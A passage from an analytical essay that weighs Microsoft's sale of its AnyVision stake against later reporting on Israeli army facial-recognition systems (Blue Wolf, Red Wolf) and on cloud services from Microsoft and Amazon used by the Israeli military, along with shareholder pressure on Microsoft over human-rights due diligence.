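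### Do commercial relationships give more control?

Microsoft's later dealings with the Israeli military test its claim about commercial relationships. They suggest that a supplier can have considerable control over a service but poor oversight of it.

Microsoft switched off some of the defence ministry's cloud and AI services in September 2025, which is evidence of its control as a supplier. A minority shareholder can't do that to a portfolio company's customer. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University had already remarked on this power in May, telling Biesecker and colleagues that a company was now "dictating terms of use to a government" in the middle of a conflict.

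Oversight was much weaker. Microsoft had admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, but it also missed activity on servers that it owned. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) writes that the Israeli intelligence unit reportedly began storing intercepted calls on Azure in 2022, about three years before Microsoft acted. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) reports that Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of them veterans of the unit, worked directly with it during those years on a segregated area of the cloud. It also cites the Guardian's estimate that Microsoft provided Israeli military intelligence units with 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war. Microsoft calls its dealings with the ministry a "standard commercial relationship".

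Even the power to switch services off has limits. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that the army had lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious motive to play down the damage, but Microsoft itself cites reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft also would not explain how it would prevent the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. Berger points out that, in the longer term, security agencies may stop relying on companies if companies cut them off often. Suppliers would then have less leverage over those agencies.

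Microsoft's claim holds for services that it hosts and can disable, but only after someone has told it about the misuse. The claim is much less convincing for AnyVision, because a commercial contract would have let Microsoft withdraw its own services from the company but would not have shown Microsoft what the army was doing with AnyVision's software.

### The campaign and the case for selling

Jewish Voice for Peace, an American group that opposes the occupation, began its campaign against the investment in the summer of 2019, before NBC's investigation appeared. With MPower Change and SumOfUs, it collected the 75,000 signatures later taken to Microsoft's headquarters. The campaigners wanted Microsoft to stop funding AnyVision and end its relationship with the company. The committee that leads the Palestinian boycott movement separately called for a boycott of AnyVision.

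Microsoft has never credited the campaign with its decision. AnyVision's marketing chief, Adam Devine, came closer to doing so when he said Microsoft had to be "sensitive to any potential risk to their brand". He was guessing as an outsider, though his company had just negotiated the sale. Press coverage and the petition both threatened Microsoft's brand, and their effects can't be separated.

Supporters of divestment argue that it withdraws money and sends a signal. The argument about money is weak here. M12 had bought new shares, so AnyVision already had the money. Unless AnyVision bought the shares back, selling them would move money from the buyer to Microsoft without reducing AnyVision's funds. The signal matters more because it could make new investors harder to find. The campaigner writing in Truthout hoped that divestment would set a precedent for the whole facial recognition industry,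 and Microsoft partly set one by deciding to give up all its minority stakes in facial recognition companies.

Other investors do not seem to have followed Microsoft. KrASIA's *SoftBank co-leads USD 235 million investment in facial recognition startup AnyVision* reports that AnyVision raised another $43 million in September 2020, six months after Microsoft announced the sale. AnyVision had raised exactly the same amount before M12 joined the 2019 round, so somebody may have counted that money twice. The next round is much better documented. On 7 July 2021 AnyVision announced it had raised $235 million, more than three times the size of the round M12 had joined. Euronews (2021) reported that SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and the American investment firm Eldridge led the round, and that other existing investors took part. Eldridge had invested alongside M12 in 2019, so it put in more money after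 the NBC report, the audit and Microsoft's departure.

SoftBank gave a commercial reason for investing. IAPP's *Facial recognition company receives $235M funding* quotes a SoftBank partner calling the technology "uniquely placed to redefine physical environment analytics". The two companies already had close ties. AnyVision's new chief executive, Avi Golan, had been an operating partner at SoftBank's Vision Fund until the year before, according to Malay Mail (2021). AnyVision announced that a SoftBank director would join its board. A board seat can give an investor more regular influence than a right to call in auditors, but it is not known whether SoftBank used the seat to ask about military customers. Neither SoftBank nor Eldridge is known to have required a public commitment like the portfolio pledge, though they may have set conditions privately.

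This history supports the main objection to divestment, that a more scrupulous shareholder makes way for others who ask fewer questions. When Microsoft sold its stake, it gave up its right to audit. Audits had proved of limited use against military secrets, but Microsoft could have ordered another if better evidence emerged, as happened with its second cloud review in 2025. AnyVision's relationship with the army did not depend on who owned its shares. The policy change also means that Microsoft can no longer use a minority investment to get a pledge from a facial recognition start-up, which may find money elsewhere without making one.

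The sale also did not end Microsoft's relationship with AnyVision. Devine said that the companies still had "a viable commercial relationship" and that the divestment "was fine for us". Mondoweiss, which supports the boycott, adds that Microsoft continued to offer AnyVision's product on its platform. As a marketing chief, Devine had reason to sound positive, but the continuing business seriously weakens the claim that the sale was a clean break. Microsoft could have written the pledge and the audit right into its commercial contract with AnyVision. If it did so, neither company announced it.

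On balance, Microsoft's sale of its stake in AnyVision was defensible, because it stopped Microsoft from profiting from a company it couldn't monitor and from lending that company its name. There is little sign that the sale changed anything for Palestinians. An investor who wants to change a company's conduct has the most leverage before investing, when the company still wants the money.

### What shareholders and rights groups now ask of Microsoft

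AnyVision has become a minor reference in this debate. Recent pressure on Microsoft concerns its cloud services, and Microsoft's own shareholders now want to know what it does with military customers.

At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, shareholders voted on whether to ask the company to report on how well its due diligence prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products. The investor network Principles for Responsible Investment lists the proposal's text under the title *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The proposal needed a majority and won 26.34%, by Microsoft's official count. A request for a report on data operations in human rights hotspots won 27.48%. According to GeekWire, that request concerned data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records. Both proposals failed, but no other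 outside proposal got more than 14%.

The Anti-Defamation League and its affiliated investment adviser, JLens, welcomed the defeat of the due diligence proposal, which they described as aligned with the boycott movement and aimed at Israel (ADL, 2025). The request is about customers in general, though Israel clearly matters to its supporters. Three of the six examples of misuse that supporters give for the 2026 version concern Israel, and the others concern China, Saudi Arabia and US immigration enforcement.

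AnyVision is not among the six, but one of the Israeli examples is connected to the checkpoints. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) alleges that Microsoft's Azure cloud has been used to maintain Rolling Stone and Al-Munaseq, two systems in Israel's permit regime. The AnyVision gates check people who hold permits under that regime. If the allegation is right, Microsoft gave up its shares in the company that supplied the gates while its own cloud supported the permit regime.

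The new proposal is on the ballot for the meeting of 8 December 2026. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, filed it with 55 other shareholders. Together they hold more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's group. They describe Microsoft's conduct as "reactive" and "narrow", and complain that its final summary of the cloud inquiry takes no responsibility for harm and does not mention remedy. They also argue that Microsoft may have deterred its staff from reporting abuses by firing four workers who had joined protests in 2025.

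IHRB was kinder to Microsoft, judging in June 2026 that its response was "more consistent with due diligence expectations" than those of two other technology companies and set a bar for others. It was impressed that Microsoft had suspended services, that senior managers had left the Israeli subsidiary, and that Microsoft had put the subsidiary under its French management. But it added that outside journalism, rather than warnings from staff, had prompted Microsoft to act. No Azure for Apartheid, the group of employees and activists, criticized Microsoft's final summary that month, telling The Canary that the document was an attempt to "whitewash" the company's role and contained "no meaningful update" since September 2025.

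IHRB's praise is reasonable for what Microsoft did once it had the evidence, but that praise was easier to earn because one of the two companies it was compared with was Palantir, which markets its military software as a "kill chain" and which IHRB accuses of cavalier disregard. Under the stricter standard in the Guiding Principles, due diligence should find a risk before the harm occurs. Microsoft did poorly by that standard with both AnyVision and its own cloud services, since each time it ordered its main investigation only after journalists had published their allegations.

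## Do the reports on Blue Wolf and Red Wolf contradict the audit?

The evidence published so far doesn't contradict the audit. The Washington Post's investigation of November 2021, which Stars and Stripes reprinted, and Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) show that the Israeli army was using facial recognition to identify Palestinians in the West Bank. Neither shows that the army used AnyVision's software, and after the audit Microsoft and AnyVision denied only AnyVision's involvement. The investigations do make the earlier allegations against AnyVision a little more plausible, because the army was acquiring this kind of technology while Covington was conducting the audit.

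### How the systems work

Wolf Pack is a database of Palestinians in the West Bank. A former soldier told the Post that it has a profile of virtually all of them, with photos, family history, education and a security rating. Amnesty adds that it records permits and licence plates, and whether the authorities want to arrest the person. Soldiers could open it only on desktop computers in secure rooms. A patrol that stopped somebody had to call a "war room", where an operator looked the person up and told the soldiers what to do. Palestinians often waited a long time for the answer.

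Blue Wolf is a phone app that soldiers can use instead of making the call. A soldier photographs a face, and the app compares it with the photos in a smaller version of Wolf Pack. If it finds a match, the screen flashes yellow to detain the person, red to arrest them or green to let them pass. Five soldiers described these colours, and the Post obtained a screenshot.

The app can recognise only people whose photos it already has, so in 2020 army units competed to collect as many as possible, for prizes such as a night off. One former soldier said his unit's target was at least 1,500 photos a week. He said children tended to pose, while older women often resisted. Soldiers could photograph people without suspecting them of anything, and Amnesty describes raids in which they did this to families in their homes.

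Red Wolf is the facial recognition system at checkpoints in Hebron. It operates in H2, the part of the city under full Israeli control, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live. According to the soldiers' testimony in Amnesty's report, it works as follows:

1. A Palestinian enters the checkpoint and stands between turnstiles, facing the cameras.
2. The software compares the face with its stored photos, before the person has shown a card.
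3. If it recognises the face, a soldier's screen shows whether the person may pass or whether soldiers should question or arrest them.
4. If it doesn't recognise the face, it adds the new photo to its records without asking for consent. A soldier can attach an ID number to the photo, and after enough crossings the software recognises the person without help.

Soldiers may turn back people whom the system does not recognise. Eyad, a resident, told Amnesty that soldiers can stop people from reaching their own houses by saying their names aren't in the database. Settlers use other roads and don't go through these checkpoints.

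Both Blue Wolf and Red Wolf perform identification, unlike AnyVision's gates at the crossings into Israel, which perform verification.

Hebron also has a wider network of street cameras, which the army calls "Hebron Smart City". The evidence that this network recognises faces is weaker. In a 2020 article, the army described cameras and radars that detect movement and unfamiliar noises. A father in the city told the Post that soldiers came to his home soon after his six-year-old daughter dropped a teaspoon from the roof, and accused him of throwing stones. His story suggests that somebody was watching closely, but not that the street cameras could identify people by their faces.

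### How good is the evidence?

The Post interviewed two former soldiers and used accounts that they and four others had given to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group that opposes the occupation. All six were anonymous. In an online brochure in June 2021, the army acknowledged part of what they described by inviting recruits to become "a Blue Wolf". Amnesty also cites an army instructional video about the app, but notes that the army has never officially confirmed that it uses facial recognition.

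Amnesty's researchers visited Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022 and interviewed 21 people, seven of them in Hebron. They relied on Breaking the Silence for information about the systems' inner workings. Their account of Red Wolf comes mainly from one commander, and two other members of the military corroborated what he said. Amnesty chose not to contact Israeli officials during the research. It asked Israel for a response on 19 April 2023, shortly before publication, and received none.

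The Post and Amnesty therefore had overlapping sources, and Amnesty cites the Post as part of its evidence for Blue Wolf, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. But other sources also support their accounts. Residents told Amnesty that soldiers at the checkpoint knew who they were before seeing any papers, and the UN's humanitarian office had recorded facial recognition at six of H2's 21 permanently staffed checkpoints in 2019.

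It is well established that these systems exist, but less certain how they are connected. Amnesty sees a "high likelihood" that Red Wolf is connected to Wolf Pack and to the photos taken with Blue Wolf, because Red Wolf displays similar information. Later in the same report, Amnesty states the connection as fact.

At an assumed rate of one false match per 100,000 comparisons, Red Wolf would produce about one false match for every three people scanned if it compared each face with those of H2's 33,000 Palestinians. If it searched the photos of all 2.7 million Palestinians in the West Bank, it would produce about 27 per person scanned. A more practical design would search a small set of local faces to find the person's ID number, then use that number to fetch their record from Wolf Pack. This would fit the commander's description of soldiers attaching ID numbers to faces, but neither investigation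 includes a technical document that could confirm it.

### The security justification

The army told the Post that its "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life. It would not discuss its capabilities. Both claims have some basis. Hebron has had attacks, including a wave of stabbings in 2015, after which the army closed most of H2 to Palestinians who did not live there. The commander who described Red Wolf said that recognising regular travellers made crossing quicker for them, though he added "in theory".

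Amnesty accepts that states must protect people from violence and that some Israeli restrictions may have begun with a legitimate security aim, but it argues that surveillance must also be lawful, necessary, proportionate and free of discrimination. In its view, facial recognition used for identification can never be proportionate, because it collects the faces of people whom nobody suspects. In Hebron it is also discriminatory, since the databases contain only Palestinians. Amnesty adds that Israel cannot justify the surveillance by the need to protect settlers, because the settlements are illegal.

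The argument about the settlements is less convincing than the one about proportionality. A state has a duty to protect people from stabbings even if they live somewhere illegally, although Israel could also protect them by moving them out. The photo competition is much harder to defend. It rewarded soldiers for the number of faces they photographed, regardless of whose they were, and the army gave the Post no figures for attacks that the photos had helped to prevent.

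How to read the audit depends partly on the definition of mass surveillance. Amnesty defines it as indiscriminate monitoring without individual suspicion, and Blue Wolf and Red Wolf clearly meet that definition. Any camera system that scanned every passer-by for a few wanted people would also meet it, including the one that TheMarker and NBC attributed to AnyVision. Covington may have cleared AnyVision by a narrower standard.

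### Who supplied the facial recognition?

Amnesty writes that it "cannot say with certainty" which companies provide the facial recognition tools. It investigates the Chinese camera maker Hikvision and the Dutch camera maker TKH Security in detail. Its researchers found cameras from both companies in East Jerusalem and suspected that some were connected to Mabat 2000, a police surveillance network there. The Wolf systems, however, belong to the army. In Hebron, the researchers did not attempt an equally thorough survey of the cameras because they feared for their safety.

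TKH replied that it had no direct business relationship with Israeli security forces and had stopped dealing with its Israeli distributor in August 2019. Hikvision did not reply.

Amnesty's focus on other companies does not show that AnyVision was innocent. AnyVision's product was software, and facial recognition software can analyse pictures from almost any manufacturer's cameras, so a Hikvision camera on a wall in Jerusalem reveals very little about whose software, if any, processes its images.

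AnyVision appears in Amnesty's report in a footnote to a general explanation of facial recognition. Amnesty cites two of the company's documents about Better Tomorrow as examples of how such products are often marketed as able to track people at any time of day in any city. The documents show only what AnyVision advertised, but the same footnote cites an army article and a newspaper report about Hebron, so a careless reader could take it as evidence that AnyVision's software was used there.

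Amnesty's silence about AnyVision's acknowledged work doesn't clear the company either. The report excludes one-to-one matching, which AnyVision's gates use. It also excludes the West Bank outside Hebron and East Jerusalem, and therefore most of the territory that "Google Ayosh" allegedly covered.

The Post comes closer to connecting AnyVision with the Wolf systems. After describing Blue Wolf, it recalls reports by NBC and TheMarker that AnyVision was helping the army build a network of face-scanning cameras. It then describes the gates at the crossings, which it says AnyVision powered, and returns to Hebron. The Post never says who made Blue Wolf or the Hebron checkpoint cameras, though readers could easily conclude from this sequence that AnyVision supplied everything in the article. It would presumably have named the company if it had evidence, as it did with the gates.

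There are other possible suppliers. The defence ministry developed its own biometric system, Basel, which the army first used in Gaza and later in the West Bank, and Israeli forces had been testing biometric identification of Palestinians since 1999. TSG, with its roadside cameras, is another candidate. AnyVision remains a plausible supplier because it already worked for the army, which is a reason to investigate it but does not show that it supplied these systems.

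### What would show that the audit was wrong?

The reports on Blue Wolf and Red Wolf don't show that the audit was wrong. People who use them to refute it conflate the claim that the army carried out this kind of surveillance with the claim that AnyVision supplied the technology. Soldiers, residents and the army's own publicity support the first claim, but neither the Post nor Amnesty offers evidence for the second, and the army could have used somebody else's software.

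The dates do not settle whether the reports contradict the audit. In November 2021 the Post wrote that the army had introduced the surveillance programme "over the past two years", or since about November 2019. Microsoft named its auditors that month and announced the result in March 2020, so the first few months of the programme probably overlapped with the audit. The photo competition took place in 2020, but the Post does not give the months, and much of it may have come after the audit.

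The Hebron checkpoints fit the period of the audit better. The UN recorded facial recognition there in 2019, and humanitarian workers and residents told Amnesty that soldiers began summoning H2's residents that year to photograph them for the system. It is unclear whether this system was already Red Wolf. Amnesty describes Red Wolf as new in 2022, but a footnote dates the commander's testimony about it to 2020.

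If AnyVision's software ran the Hebron checkpoints in 2019, that would seriously undermine the company's account. AnyVision had acknowledged only the crossings between the West Bank and Israel, whereas the Hebron checkpoints are inside a Palestinian city. A contract, licence record or technical file tying AnyVision to them would be the most direct evidence against the audit.

Other discoveries might not contradict the audit. If AnyVision began to supply the army after March 2020, the audit could have been right when Covington finished it. If AnyVision's software powered Mabat 2000, that would support NBC's report about the police in East Jerusalem, but the denial after the audit may not have covered the police. Proof that AnyVision had supplied a secret army system in 2019 would refute what the evidence had supposedly "demonstrated", but not the statement that Covington "could not substantiate"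 a breach.

The Wolf systems also differ from the programme NBC's sources described, in which cameras followed people throughout the West Bank. Blue Wolf runs on soldiers' phones, and Red Wolf runs at checkpoints. The Hebron street network looks more like "Google Ayosh", but it covers one city and may not recognise faces. Still, the reports should give readers who found a secret programme to identify Palestinians far-fetched less reason to doubt NBC's anonymous sources, though they give almost no new evidence about whether AnyVision was involved.

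### Corsight and Amazon in Gaza

Later reports from Gaza show the army using other companies' technology. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that the army was using facial recognition there, including software from Corsight, another Israeli company. According to the summary of the Times report in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* (2026), the army tried to identify people in crowds and drone footage, and the technology sometimes mistook civilians for terrorists.

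On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents and interviews with military sources, that early in the war the army had moved 3.5 million photos of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service. The Jerusalem Post reported that an army department called Rolling Stone uploaded the photos, and that the army used Rekognition to look for Israeli hostages as well as suspected militants. Microsoft's shareholders use the name Rolling Stone for a system in Israel's permit regime that allegedly ran on Azure. If the two are connected, the same operation may have relied on both Amazon and Microsoft.

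It is hard to tell from the number of photos how many people the army could recognise. Gaza and the West Bank together have close to five million Palestinians, but 3.5 million photos could include many pictures of the same person. The origin of the photos is also uncertain. Nordlund (2026) writes in *Israel tog hjälp av Amazon för att identifiera palestinier*, published by the Swedish news site Omni, that they came from Israeli checkpoints. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short digest of Haaretz's coverage, says it is unclear exactly where all of them came from or whether the system ever became operational. This more cautious account is safer, since The Jerusalem Post also refers to "experiments".

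Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and would not discuss a customer without that customer's consent. It denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, beyond routine visits by customers. The army declined to comment on its contracts. Amazon's defence would be reasonable if the army had only rented storage without saying why, but the Guardian reported that Rolling Stone had notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. If that notice mentioned facial recognition, Amazon could know what the files were for without looking inside them. Amazon could also check its own business records, as Microsoft did when it investigated Unit 8200's use of Azure.
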